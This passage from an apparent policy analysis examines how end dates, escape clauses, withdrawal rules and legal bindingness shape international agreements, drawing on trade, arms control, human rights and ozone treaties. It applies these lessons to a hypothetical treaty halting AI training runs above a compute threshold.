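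That advice assumes that the end dates caused the shorter talks. This is hard to establish from the sample because governments decide which agreements get end dates. A routine sale of surplus wheat is quick to negotiate and ends when the wheat has been delivered, while a human rights treaty takes longer and is usually meant to be permanent. The number of parties and the depth of their commitments can also affect how long talks take. Urgency could produce the same pattern, since governments in a hurry may both negotiate quickly and settle for a temporary arrangement. And a sample of agreements leaves out talks that failed, so it can't show whether an end date would have saved any of them.

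A shorter first negotiation can also mean more negotiating in total. If a permanent treaty takes two years to negotiate and a five-year treaty takes one, four rounds of the five-year treaty will take four years. The extra negotiating may still be worthwhile for a halt treaty if the alternative is having nothing ready when a crisis comes.

### The coffee agreement of 1962

The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 illustrates how an end date affects bargaining. Coffee prices had fallen by more than half since 1954, and delegates from 58 countries met in New York in July 1962 to limit exports. Bilder (1963) describes the negotiations in *The International Coffee Agreement*. The large established producers, led by Brazil and Colombia, wanted export quotas based mainly on available supply and past market shares. The African producers were growing quickly and wanted shares that would change with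 demand. On August 24, one day before the conference had to end, the main participants agreed on quotas that fixed each country's share for three years, after which the members would review it.

Koremenos argues that the members could not have settled the fight over shares without the limited duration. Brazil could protect its position for a few years, and the African producers could expect to do better next time. The members did change the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent under the 1962 agreement to 30.8 percent under the 1983 agreement. In *Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?* (2002), Koremenos built a separate theory around this case, in which states use end dates and renegotiation to allow for unpredictable changes in bargaining power.

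Bilder's history makes the case less clear-cut, because guidelines the United Nations adopted in 1947 already limited commodity agreements to five years, with a review at least every three. The delegates therefore didn't invent the five-year term to break their deadlock over quotas. Knowing that the agreement would end may have made those who lost out on quotas readier to accept it, but the dispute still almost made the conference fail.

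The end date probably mattered more in Washington. Koremenos thinks the United States would not have joined a permanent agreement, since it was departing from its free-market principles to keep Latin American economies from collapsing during the Cold War. The Senate's reaction supports her view, as its Foreign Relations Committee was worried about even a five-year term and recommended that Congress pass the necessary legislation for only two years at first.

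The agreement also shows that an end date needs a clear starting point. Under the text published by the United Nations (1963), it would last until the end of the "fifth full coffee year after its entry into force". A coffee year ran from October to September. The UK Foreign Office's *International Coffee Agreement 1962* (1965) records that the agreement entered into force provisionally on July 1, 1963, and definitively on December 27. Five full coffee years from July end on September 30, 1968, while five from December end a year later. The members used the 1968 date. A standby halt treaty would have even more possible starting points, because its term could run from signature, entry into force or activation. If the term ran from entry into force, a five-year treaty activated in its fifth year might provide a halt of only a few months.

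### What happens as the date approaches

The coffee producers and consumers handled the first expiry of their agreement well. According to the United Nations' *International Coffee Agreement, 1968* (1968), their council approved a replacement in February 1968, more than seven months before the old agreement ended. The new one took effect provisionally on October 1, the day after the old one ended, according to the United Nations treaty record.

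The members had less success two decades later. In July 1989, with another agreement due to expire and talks about new quotas deadlocked, they suspended the quota system, and coffee prices fell steeply. Koremenos describes the cartel's end as the end of a treatment that had worked, because prices had stabilized, Latin American economies had diversified and the Cold War was over. That description is generous, since the breakdown left many growers much poorer.

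Nuclear arms control has had more trouble with end dates. When the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and Russia expired in December 2009, its replacement, New START, was not ready. American inspectors lost access to Russian nuclear bases for more than a year, as Koremenos notes, until New START entered into force on February 5, 2011.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Under Article XIV, the treaty would last ten years, and the two governments could extend it by up to five. They extended it by the full five years on February 3, 2021, two days before it would have expired. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement. The negotiators had chosen its term in 2010, when relations were fairly good, and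 could not have known what relations would be like when it ran out.

The three treaties differ in what would happen if the parties couldn't agree on what came next. Under the NPT, a majority could extend the treaty for everyone, and Article X did not list expiry among the options. The 1962 coffee agreement would lapse unless members with enough votes chose to extend or renegotiate it. New START would lapse unless both governments agreed to extend it, and its text allowed only one extension. For a halt treaty, the choice of default could matter more than the number of years. If the halt lapses unless renewed, any party with a veto over renewal can end it by doing nothing. The treaty could instead continue unless the parties vote to end it, which would still give them a regular occasion to reconsider.

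An end date also gives the parties a reason to prepare for the treaty's expiry. Suppose a halt bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP for three years and limits nothing else. Developers could spend those years buying chips, building data centers and testing new methods in smaller runs. When the halt ended, they could train on a much larger scale than before it. Each government would expect its rivals to do this and would have good reason to do the same. The halt would still have given safety researchers three years to work, but AI progress after it might be unusually fast.

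Cheating is also more tempting near a treaty's end, when a party has less future cooperation to lose. In the earlier textbook game (3 a year for complying, 5 for cheating, 1 a year after a collapse), a state gains 2 by cheating in the final year of a treaty that nobody will renew, and loses nothing later. If the other state expects this, it has no reason to comply in the final year either, and the same reasoning applies to the year before.

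Fearon gives this problem little weight because it depends on narrow assumptions, such as everyone knowing exactly when the last period will be. A written end date comes close to meeting that assumption, unless the parties think they might renew. Suppose each state values a payoff next year at 90 percent of the same payoff this year, and a renewal would be permanent. Future cooperation is then worth 18 more than collapse. If the payoff from cheating is 5, a state does best to comply in the final year if it sees at least an 11 percent chance of renewal. The necessary chance rises to 33 percent if the payoff is 9, and to 89 percent if it is 19. A fixed end date is therefore fairly safe when cheating brings only a modest gain, but much riskier if one secret training run could give a country a lasting lead.

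## What must it cost to suspend or leave a treaty?

An end date releases every party from a treaty at once, whereas escape and withdrawal clauses release one party at a time, usually while the others stay bound. If a government loses nothing by using such a clause, it will do so whenever compliance is inconvenient. If it would lose a great deal, a government in serious trouble may break the treaty instead.

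*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) uses a formal model to find a penalty between these extremes. The model covers trade, where governments often face sudden demands to protect an industry from imports. The reasoning also applies to other agreements that governments want to keep but can't always honor.

### How the model works

Two identical countries trade with each other and choose their import barriers in every period. The payoffs follow the pattern of the earlier textbook game, and a country cheats by raising its barriers.

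Rosendorff and Milner add political shocks. Pressure from firms on their government changes unpredictably from one period to the next, perhaps because a new foreign competitor appears or campaign finance reform alters the firms' influence. Each government knows how strong the pressure at home is now, but not how strong it is abroad or will become. The gain from raising trade barriers is usually small, but sometimes it is so large that even a government that values the agreement will raise them. Without an escape clause, the other country then raises its own barriers permanently, and cooperation ends.

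An escape clause in a trade agreement gives each government a third option besides complying and cheating. It can raise its trade barriers for one period, accept a penalty, and return to compliance in the next. The other country doesn't retaliate, because it may want to do the same one day.

The government therefore compares its gain from raising barriers, the price of suspension, and the value of preserving the agreement. It cheats only if the gain and the price both exceed that value. Otherwise, it complies if the gain is smaller than the price, and suspends and pays if the gain is larger.

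A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect of putting a cost on suspension. Suppose that in each period a government's gain from suspending is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and that the treaty's future is always worth 7 to that government.

| Price of suspending | Government complies | Government suspends and pays | Government breaks the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | 70% | n/a | 30% |
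| 1 | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 9 | 70% | 0% | 30% |

Without a suspension clause, the government breaks the treaty whenever its gain from doing so exceeds 7, which happens in 30 percent of periods. The treaty then has only about a 3 percent chance of lasting ten periods. If suspending has a price of 6, the government suspends in 40 percent of periods but never breaks the treaty, because paying 6 is better than losing 7. At a price of 1, the treaty also survives, but the government complies in only 10 percent of periods. At a price of 9, the government never uses the clause, because breaking the treaty costs it only 7.

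In the full model, the treaty's value depends on the price, because each country suffers when the other suspends. If both countries face a price of 6 and their shocks are unrelated, both comply in 36 percent of periods. At a price of 1, both comply in only 1 percent, and the treaty could hardly still be worth 7 to either of them. A high price also has a drawback, because the other country doesn't receive the payment in the model. Rosendorff and Milner show that the two governments would agree on the price that makes the treaty most valuable to them. If that price is so high that they would rather cheat than pay it, they choose the highest price they would still pay.

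Governments that care less about the future are willing to pay less to stay in the treaty, so the price of suspending it has to be lower. Rosendorff and Milner, who count a paid suspension as cooperation, conclude that a suitable price makes cooperation possible however little the governments care about the future. But very impatient governments would need a price close to zero, and their treaty would survive without changing much of what they did.

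A government pays willingly, because doing so shows that it intends to return to compliance. An international institution only has to check that the government has paid and inform the other governments, so an agency under the example treaty could do this without any power to punish.

The drafters of a standby treaty would have to set the price years before anyone paid it, and it matters whether they set it too high or too low. If the treaty's future turned out to be worth 5 instead of 7, a price of 6 would be too high, and the government in the example would break the treaty in half of all periods. A price of 4 would preserve the treaty, with suspensions in 60 percent of periods. In trade, a price that is too low seems the safer mistake, because a government can remove a tariff the next year. A low price is more dangerous in a halt, because a country that suspends the halt for one training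 run keeps the resulting model.

The two countries in the model agree easily on the cost because they are identical. Rosendorff and Milner note that a country that can absorb shocks would prefer a higher cost, while one whose government gives in easily to lobbies would prefer a lower one. The parties to a halt treaty would differ greatly, so setting the cost could become a distribution problem of its own.

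Even so, Rosendorff and Milner expect escape clauses to make treaties easier to conclude. Like an end date, a right to suspend makes the terms less permanent. States that can't tell who will need relief also have less reason to fight over those terms. Rosendorff and Milner also think that suspending one obligation is easier than renegotiating a whole agreement.

### Evidence from trade

If the model is right, governments should use escape clauses more often when they cost less to use. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the predecessor of the World Trade Organization (WTO), had several. The main one, Article XIX, let a government protect an industry that imports had seriously injured, but the exporting countries could demand compensation and retaliate if they didn't get it. Antidumping duties, which are tariffs on goods that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices, required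 no compensation. According to Rosendorff and Milner, governments used Article XIX 150 times between 1950 and 1994, and the antidumping clause more than 2,000 times after 1970.

These counts don't prove that American firms avoided the escape clause because of its cost. The economists Wendy Hansen and Thomas Prusa thought firms avoided it because they were less likely to win such cases. Rosendorff and Milner reply that firms lost because relief under the clause was costly for the government, which made officials reluctant to grant it.

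Importing countries also pressed exporters to limit their own sales through "voluntary export restraints." The WTO agreements banned these restraints and made the official escape clause easier to use by barring exporting countries from retaliating during the first three years of its use. Rosendorff and Milner see this as evidence that states deliberately choose how hard an escape clause is to use.

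Other research suggests that compensation mattered less than the model implies. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc found that compensation and retaliation under Article XIX had dwindled to a trivial role, as Helfer recounts in *Flexibility in International Agreements*. Instead, a country that wanted relief had to show that its circumstances met the criteria for an exception, and other members could challenge its claim before the WTO, as they did when the United States put emergency tariffs on steel in 2002.

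Requiring proof works best when other governments can observe the reason for a suspension. Bown and Crowley (2013) draw on a theory in which governments tolerate extra protection during surges in trade, when the temptation to defect is greatest. Everyone can see a surge in customs data. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a government can't see how much political pressure its partner is under, so it is more useful to require the partner to give something up in return for suspending, which it will do only if its need is strong enough. A halt treaty might need both requirements. Japan could show the other parties evidence of a cyberattack, but it might be unwilling to show them an intelligence report that a country outside the treaty was catching up.

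Whether escape clauses lead governments to promise more is harder to test. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, studied this with antidumping rules. A government can use these rules only if it has a domestic antidumping mechanism, so they compared states with and without one. They found that states about to join the WTO tended to create a mechanism for that reason, which would bias a simple comparison. After they corrected for this with statistical models, states with a mechanism were significantly more likely to join the WTO, to accept tighter legal limits on their tariffs, and to charge lower tariffs in practice.

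Lower tariffs don't necessarily mean freer trade, however. *The Political Economy of Designing International Trade Institutions* (Kucik 2010) describes critics who think governments merely replaced tariffs with less visible barriers, above all antidumping duties. Similarly, a government could accept a very low compute threshold in a halt treaty because it expected to suspend the halt often.

Kucik argues that some agreements are more flexible than others because flexibility benefits some firms at the expense of others. Firms that compete with imports want escape clauses, while exporters want strict rules because they lose sales when a trading partner suspends its obligations or retaliates. In 330 trade agreements since 1960, he found that the mix of these industries in a country strongly predicted the terms.

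Two agreements that Turkey made in 1998 illustrate his argument. The one with Slovakia restricted all five of the most common escape routes, while the one with Hungary had rules on only two, leaving the parties freer to use the rest. Hungary imported $64 million worth of Turkish goods that year, compared with Slovakia's $20 million, so more of its firms had reason to want protection. Its larger market also gave it more bargaining power. AI developers that expected to benefit from a suspension would probably lobby in the same way for a clause that was easy to invoke.

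### Evidence from emergencies

Governments that suspend human rights treaties face a different kind of consequence. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European and American human rights conventions let a government suspend certain rights in an emergency, which lawyers call derogating.

Under Article 4 of the Covenant, a government may suspend rights only in an emergency that threatens "the life of the nation" and that it has officially proclaimed. It may restrict rights only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it may never suspend the bans on torture and slavery. It owes no compensation, but it must make the suspension public and tell the UN Secretary-General which rights it has suspended, why, and when the measures will end.

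In *Emergency and Escape*, Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss (2011) assembled data on derogations from the three treaties and on emergencies worldwide to study which governments accept this burden. Counting each country in each year separately, they found 1,193 cases between 1977 and 2007 in which a member faced an emergency and could have derogated. Governments did so in only about 20 percent of them. The full dataset contains 586 derogations by 33 states, including 264 by Peru.

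Stable democracies were more likely to derogate than other countries, and so were countries whose courts could review the government's actions. When the researchers tested all their explanations together, the estimates implied that stable democracy multiplied the odds of derogating by about 2.5 and that such courts roughly doubled them. The result for courts only just passes the usual test of statistical significance.

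Hafner-Burton and colleagues think that governments derogate mainly to reassure people at home. By giving public notice, a government signals to voters and judges that the restrictions are lawful and temporary, and gives them something to hold it to. After Britain derogated from the European Convention in 2001, following the September 11 attacks, the home secretary said that his head would be on the block if he got it wrong. Receiving aid from the United States and the European Union, or trading with them, made no measurable difference to whether a government derogated, which counts against the idea that governments were trying to satisfy foreign powers.

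A government that has little to fear from voters or courts can violate the treaty without notifying anyone. When such governments do derogate, they tend to give less information and to keep the derogation in place for years. Eric Neumayer's *Do governments mean business when they derogate?*, which covers 1981 to 2008, found that autocracies violated more rights during derogations, including rights that the Covenant never allows them to suspend, while democracies showed no statistically significant change.

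According to *Pandemic Pass?*, the link with democracy did not hold for derogations from the Covenant during the COVID-19 pandemic. Guatemala filed 18 and Peru 17.

If publicity were the only consequence of suspending a halt treaty, it would probably weigh more heavily on the United States than on China. An American president who suspended the halt would have to defend the decision in Congress, in the courts and at the next election. The Chinese government would face much less of this pressure. To burden both countries, the treaty would have to attach a consequence that other parties could observe, such as extra inspections or handing over some AI chips for a time.

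Arms control treaties rarely allow suspension at all. Rosendorff and Milner note that the US–Soviet treaties on missile defenses and intermediate-range missiles had no escape clause, although a party could leave. They suggest that leaders face fewer domestic surprises in arms control, where the public is less organized and the military often takes part in the negotiations. Another possible reason is that even a brief suspension could give one side a lasting military advantage.

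Leaving out an escape clause doesn't prevent suspensions. New START had none, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 anyway.

### Leaving altogether

Withdrawal terms vary widely. Members can leave the International Monetary Fund whenever they like, but the Paris Agreement and the Energy Charter Treaty have much stricter terms (Huikuri 2023).

| Treaty | When a party may give notice | Length of notice | Must it give a reason? |
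|---|---|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund | Any time | None | No |
| Paris Agreement | Three years after entry into force | One year | No |
| Energy Charter Treaty | Five years after the treaty takes effect for that party | One year, but existing investments stay protected for 20 more | No |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Any time | Six months | Yes |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Any time | Three months | Yes |
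| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Any time | One year, or longer during an armed conflict | Yes |

A notice period gives the other parties time to react to a departure. A waiting period, like the first three years of the Paris Agreement, prevents parties from starting to leave too soon. Helfer reports that Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, found longer notice periods in treaties that address an enforcement problem and longer waiting periods in treaties that address a commitment problem, in which governments want to bind themselves or their successors.

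The earlier textbook game shows why notice helps with enforcement. A state that cheats receives 5 instead of 3 because its partner, unaware of the cheating, keeps complying for a year. A state that gives a year's notice and complies until it leaves gets no such advantage, because its partner can stop complying the same day. However, requiring notice does not stop a state from staying in the treaty and cheating secretly.

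Waiting and notice periods delayed the United States' departure from the Paris Agreement by more than three years. President Trump announced the withdrawal on June 1, 2017, but it did not take effect until November 4, 2020, the day after the election that he lost. The United States rejoined in early 2021 and gave notice again after he returned to office.

If a state can leave and return this easily, withdrawal works like a suspension that costs nothing. If a treaty made suspension costly, its members might leave and rejoin instead, just as governments in the GATT chose antidumping duties over the official escape clause. The drafters of a halt treaty would therefore have to consider what suspension, departure and return each cost.

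How much a party loses by leaving also depends on whether the treaty still binds the others. A two-party treaty ends when one party leaves, but a treaty with more parties normally continues without it. If the United Kingdom left the example treaty during a halt and the other four stayed, British companies could train new models while their main competitors could not.

By contrast, any of the five parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 could end it for all of them with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits on warships lapsed at the end of 1936. Under this rule, a state cannot leave and benefit from the others' continued restraint, but any state can end the whole treaty.

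That power can be valuable even if nobody uses it, because governments threaten to leave in order to win concessions. According to Helfer, the United States withdrew from the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s to put pressure on other members, and later rejoined both. States do leave treaties, but not often. Helfer counted 1,546 departures from 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004.

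### Extraordinary events

Arms control treaties typically allow a party to leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found this condition in the ABM Treaty, the NPT and several others. (The NPT's notice period is three months under Article X, not six as Finke states.) The departing state has to give its reasons, but it alone decides whether they are good enough.

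The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defenses against long-range missiles and had no end date. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002. President George W. Bush said that the treaty hindered efforts to protect Americans from future missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states, and that the world had changed since the Cold War. The Soviet Union had collapsed ten years earlier and the attacks he described had not happened, so these were extraordinary events only in a loose sense. Russia objected, but the treaty gave it no way to overrule him. The day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a nuclear arms reduction treaty that had never entered into force.

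North Korea used the NPT's withdrawal clause twice. In March 1993 it gave notice, then suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, and argued that only one day of notice remained. It gave as its reasons hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Many parties do not recognize this withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

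The condition about extraordinary events didn't hold back either country. The notice period did more in 1993, because it left three months for diplomacy, but in 2003 it left almost none. A halt treaty could avoid this problem by requiring a party that cancels its notice to begin the full notice period again if it later decides to leave.

A longer notice period would not make a state give up what it built as a member. A withdrawing state remains legally responsible for violations it committed before its withdrawal took effect, as Helfer (2010) notes in *Exiting Custom*. That responsibility helps the other parties little if they cannot enforce it.

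Some treaties make leaving hardest in a crisis. A state that withdraws from the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons during an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends. The Geneva Conventions have a similar rule, which keeps a government from abandoning its duties when they matter most. A halt treaty could similarly let parties leave fairly easily in the dormant phase but not in the active phase.

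### If the treaty has no withdrawal clause

The example treaty doesn't mention withdrawal. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) has default rules for this situation. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) counts thirteen articles in the Convention that deal with ending or leaving treaties. The United States has signed the Convention but not ratified it, although it accepts many of the rules as customary law.

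Article 54 allows a party to leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. The United Kingdom could therefore leave the example treaty if the other four agreed.

Without the other parties' consent, a state that wanted to leave would have to rely on Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which applies when a treaty has no terms on ending or leaving it. Under Article 56, a party may withdraw only if it can show that the drafters intended to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. Lawyers could argue either side. Arms control treaties usually allow withdrawal, which suggests that states expect such a right. But a halt that any party could abandon would be of little use, and the drafters might appear to have left out a standard clause on purpose.

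Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances. A party can use it only if the parties did not foresee the change and the original circumstances were an essential basis for their consent. The change must also radically transform the party's remaining obligations. This standard is high, and in 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use it to leave a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube.

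Finke thinks Article 62 might apply to an AI agreement if a country outside it gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members had, but that seems doubtful for a standby halt treaty. The drafters would almost certainly discuss this possibility, so they could hardly claim later that they had not foreseen it. A rival's progress would also make the halt more disadvantageous for the parties, but it would not obviously change their obligations, since they would still have to refrain from the same training runs. If governments want the right to leave when an outsider catches up, they should write it into the treaty.

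## How binding, how precise and how much delegated should the rules be?

A government's need for a right to suspend or leave an agreement depends on how tightly the agreement binds it. Governments can put a ban on training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP in a ratified treaty, or in a joint declaration that creates no legal duty. They can replace the number with a phrase such as "no dangerous training". They can also decide whether to let anyone else judge what the phrase means.

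Political scientists and lawyers, including Duncan Snidal of the rational design project, developed a common vocabulary for these choices in *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000). The paper defines legalization by three characteristics. Obligation means that a rule legally binds the parties, so that others can judge their conduct by the general rules and procedures of international law. Precision means that the rule unambiguously defines what it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation means that the parties have authorized third parties to apply and interpret the rules, settle disputes, and possibly make further rules.

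Legalization is different from strictness. A treaty ban on training runs above 10³⁵ FLOP would be just as legalized as a ban above 10²⁵, even though the higher limit would not stop anyone. The definition of legalization also leaves out whether states comply, so that researchers can use it to study whether legalization improves compliance.

### The three scales

Unconditional duties, written in language that shows an intent to be bound, rank highest on the obligation scale. Abbott and colleagues cite the rule that an embassy's archives are "inviolable at any time and wherever they may be." Reservations, conditions and escape clauses place a rule lower. The UN climate convention, for instance, requires governments to limit emissions but lets them consider their own development priorities. Duties merely to try rank lower still, followed by recommendations and guidelines. The scale ends with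 texts that expressly deny any legal force, such as the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West agreement on security and human rights.

If a state breaks a binding rule, the injured state can demand reparation and, within limits, lawfully retaliate. Under a non-binding text, the injured state can only complain and apply political pressure.

Escape and withdrawal clauses count as flexibility in rational design theory and as weaker obligation in the legalization framework. The "extraordinary events" clause in arms control treaties, for example, weakens the obligation, but Abbott and colleagues note that negotiators originally added it to limit what might have looked like an unconditional right to leave.

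A highly precise rule leaves only narrow questions of interpretation, but when a rule is extremely vague, nobody can tell whether a party is complying. For example, the labor agreement that accompanied the North American Free Trade Agreement required governments to "provide for high labor standards."

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, from standards, such as a ban on reckless driving. Legislators who write a rule decide in advance what is unacceptable, while those who write a standard leave a court to decide afterwards, when it knows the facts. Countries can rely on standards at home because they have courts to interpret them, but often no court has that power between states, so each government interprets a vague duty for itself. This is why Abbott and colleagues consider precision especially important in international agreements.

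A precise rule can have less effect than a vague one. A limit of 55 miles per hour doesn't slow drivers who normally do 50, but a "drive slowly" sign might bring them down to 40.

Delegation has two scales, one for settling disputes and one for making and carrying out rules. Dispute settlement ranges from political bargaining through mediation and arbitration to courts that issue binding judgments and hear cases from private parties. A body with little authority over rules may only host negotiations or make recommendations. One with more may monitor states and publish the results, and the most powerful can issue and enforce binding regulations.

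Abbott and colleagues sort agreements into eight types by marking each characteristic as high or low.

| Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property |
| High | Low | High | The European Economic Community's original competition rules |
| High | High | Low | US–Soviet arms control treaties |
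| Low | High | Moderate | Agenda 21, a 1992 plan for sustainable development |
| High | Low | Low | The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer |
| Low | Low | Moderate | The World Bank |
| Low | High | Low | The Helsinki Final Act |
| Low | Low | Low | The Group of 7 |

Abbott and colleagues conclude that obligation, precision and delegation can vary independently in principle. But they rate delegation as "moderate" in two rows of their table, because states almost never give a court power over rules that aren't binding. The bodies in those rows have administrative or operational tasks. In practice, strong delegation usually requires strong obligation, so a drafter has fewer than eight realistic combinations to choose from.

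The European competition rules show why a drafter might want low precision with high delegation. Governments knew in 1957 they wanted to ban price-fixing, so they named it in the treaty. They couldn't foresee every other way companies might restrict competition, so they added a general ban and let the European Court of Justice apply it. The court's judgments and further regulations later made the rules much more exact.

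The example treaty from earlier sections is the same type as the US–Soviet arms control treaties. Its ban is binding and sets an exact number, but no third party has authority over it.

### Why governments choose hard or soft law

Hard law, in its full form, is binding and precise and delegates suitable authority to third parties. Soft law is weaker in at least one of these respects. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal explained why states might prefer one or the other in a companion article, *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000).

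Hard law makes promises more credible. A government that breaks a legal commitment gives other states reason to doubt its other legal commitments, and it may face claims before a court. Guzman (2003) similarly argues that a formal treaty, mandatory dispute settlement and monitoring each add credibility because a state loses more by violating the agreement. Hard law also makes an agreement easier to enforce, because the parties have a settled text and procedure for handling disagreements. A government accused of an illegal training run would have to argue about what the treaty says and could not simply reply that its interests had changed.

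Hard law takes more work to negotiate than soft law because negotiators take more care over a text that will bind their governments. Legislatures may have to approve it, whereas an American president can endorse a declaration without going to the Senate. States also lose some sovereignty under hard law, especially when they let an outside body interpret the rules or inspect sites on their territory. Soft law makes compromise easier between governments that want different things, and lets them see how a rule works before they commit to it.

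Harder law can leave the parties worse off, even apart from the difficulty of negotiating it. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, point out that sanctions deter violations but also hurt the parties when deterrence fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each violation causes the parties a total loss of 5 before any sanction. In a soft agreement, the chance of a violation is 30 percent and the sanction takes 4 from the violator without benefiting anyone else, so the expected loss is 0.3 × (5 + 4) = 2.7. In a hard agreement, the chance falls to 20 percent but the sanction takes 10, so the expected loss is 0.2 × (5 + 10) = 3, slightly more than in the soft agreement.

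If each violation causes a loss of 20 instead of 5, the expected loss is 7.2 under the soft agreement and 6 under the hard one. A single secret training run during a halt could do great harm, which is a reason to make the central duty of a halt treaty hard. A late report about a small data center would do much less harm, so a softer rule might be enough.

### What uncertainty implies

Conjecture F1 predicts that governments will make an agreement more flexible when they know less about the future, but it doesn't predict which part they will make flexible. In terms of legalization, they have several options. They can write a vague rule and work out its meaning later, write an exact rule and make it non-binding, or write an exact, binding rule and authorize a body to update it. The last option fits conjecture C2, which predicts that uncertainty leads to centralization.

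Guzman and Meyer give another reason to choose non-binding rules. When states are unsure whether the current rules will keep suiting them, soft law can let one state or a small group depart from a rule and lead the others toward a better one, without waiting for everyone to approve an amendment. This could work well for methods of testing AI models, where other countries might quickly adopt a better method that one country developed. It would be dangerous for the halt itself, because the first country to depart from the threshold might be resuming the race rather than improving the rule.

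Governments prefer different options because some fear being trapped by a rule that turns out badly, while others fear that a rival will cheat.

| Form of the rule | Example | If a government fears being trapped | If a government fears cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding but vague | "No party may train dangerously capable models" | It can adopt a convenient reading | Its rival can do the same |
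| Exact but non-binding | A declared limit of 10²⁵ FLOP | It can exceed the limit without breaking the law | It can recognize a breach but has no legal remedy |
| Exact, binding and open to updates | A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP that a council can change | It needs a vote, veto or exit in case the council goes too far | It always has a definite limit to check against |

Suppose a treaty bans training "dangerously capable" models, and governments can argue that this means anything from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. One government could then defend a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP as legal, even if its rivals thought they had agreed to stop at 10²⁵. The rivals would have no clear violation to point to, because of the same vagueness that protects governments from a bad rule.

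The effect of vagueness can reverse depending on who interprets the rule. If a strong court or agency interprets it, vagueness gives that body more power, so a government that fears being trapped may want exact wording. At the 1998 conference that set up the International Criminal Court, the United States asked for clear and specific definitions of each crime to limit the court's discretion. *The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley 2008) observes that precision is a sign of high legalization but may be a sign of low delegation.

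The United States might worry both that China would hide a training run and that a fixed threshold would stop American companies from building defenses against a new cyberattack. Softening the whole treaty would ease the second worry but worsen the first. An exact rule with a procedure for updating it can address both, provided the United States trusts the procedure.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It followed the Vienna Convention of 1985, which was binding but very general. The protocol added exact limits, requiring industrialized countries to cut their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, to half the 1986 level by the end of the 1990s.

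Governments were still unsure how much damage the chemicals did and how quickly industry could replace them. Under Article 6, expert panels therefore assess the science, technology and economics at least every four years. Based on these assessments, the parties can change the limits through the adjustment procedure in Article 2.

The secretariat has to circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties must try to reach consensus, but as a last resort they can vote. Adoption then requires two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries covered by special rules and a majority of the other countries. The decision binds every party without ratification, even those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice.

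In London in June 1990, the parties replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phaseout by 2000. Two years later, in Copenhagen, they brought the date for industrialized countries forward to 1996. But the adjustment procedure covers only substances that are already controlled. To add new ones, the parties in London had to adopt an amendment, which bound only the states that ratified it. The London adjustment took effect in March 1991 and the amendment in August 1992.

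The protocol's obligation and precision are high. Abbott and colleagues grade its delegation as low because no independent third party has much authority to implement the rules. A committee of parties reviews cases of noncompliance, and arbitration or court settlement is compulsory only for states that opt in.

That grade seems too low for the adjustment procedure. Bradley and Kelley count a grant of authority to a collective body of states as delegation, and the meeting of the parties can make binding rules over a member's objection. The protocol is near the bottom of the scale for settling disputes but fairly near the top of the one for making rules. A single grade obscures this rule-making power, which is the feature that would interest the drafters of a halt treaty most.

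A similar procedure would let the parties to a halt treaty lower the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP without another round of ratification, though they would probably need something faster than six months' notice and another six months' wait. Governments might also be less willing to accept majority votes than they were under the ozone treaty. That treaty's parties have made all their adjustments by consensus, and substitutes for CFCs became available fairly quickly. A government that lost a vote on the compute threshold might have to give up a planned model and have no substitute for it.

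### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, delegates more than the Montreal Protocol and also deals with a danger that states might hide. Under Article I, each party promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. The convention allows no reservations to its articles. Its "extraordinary events" clause lets a party withdraw with 90 days' notice, so its obligation is very high but short of the maximum.

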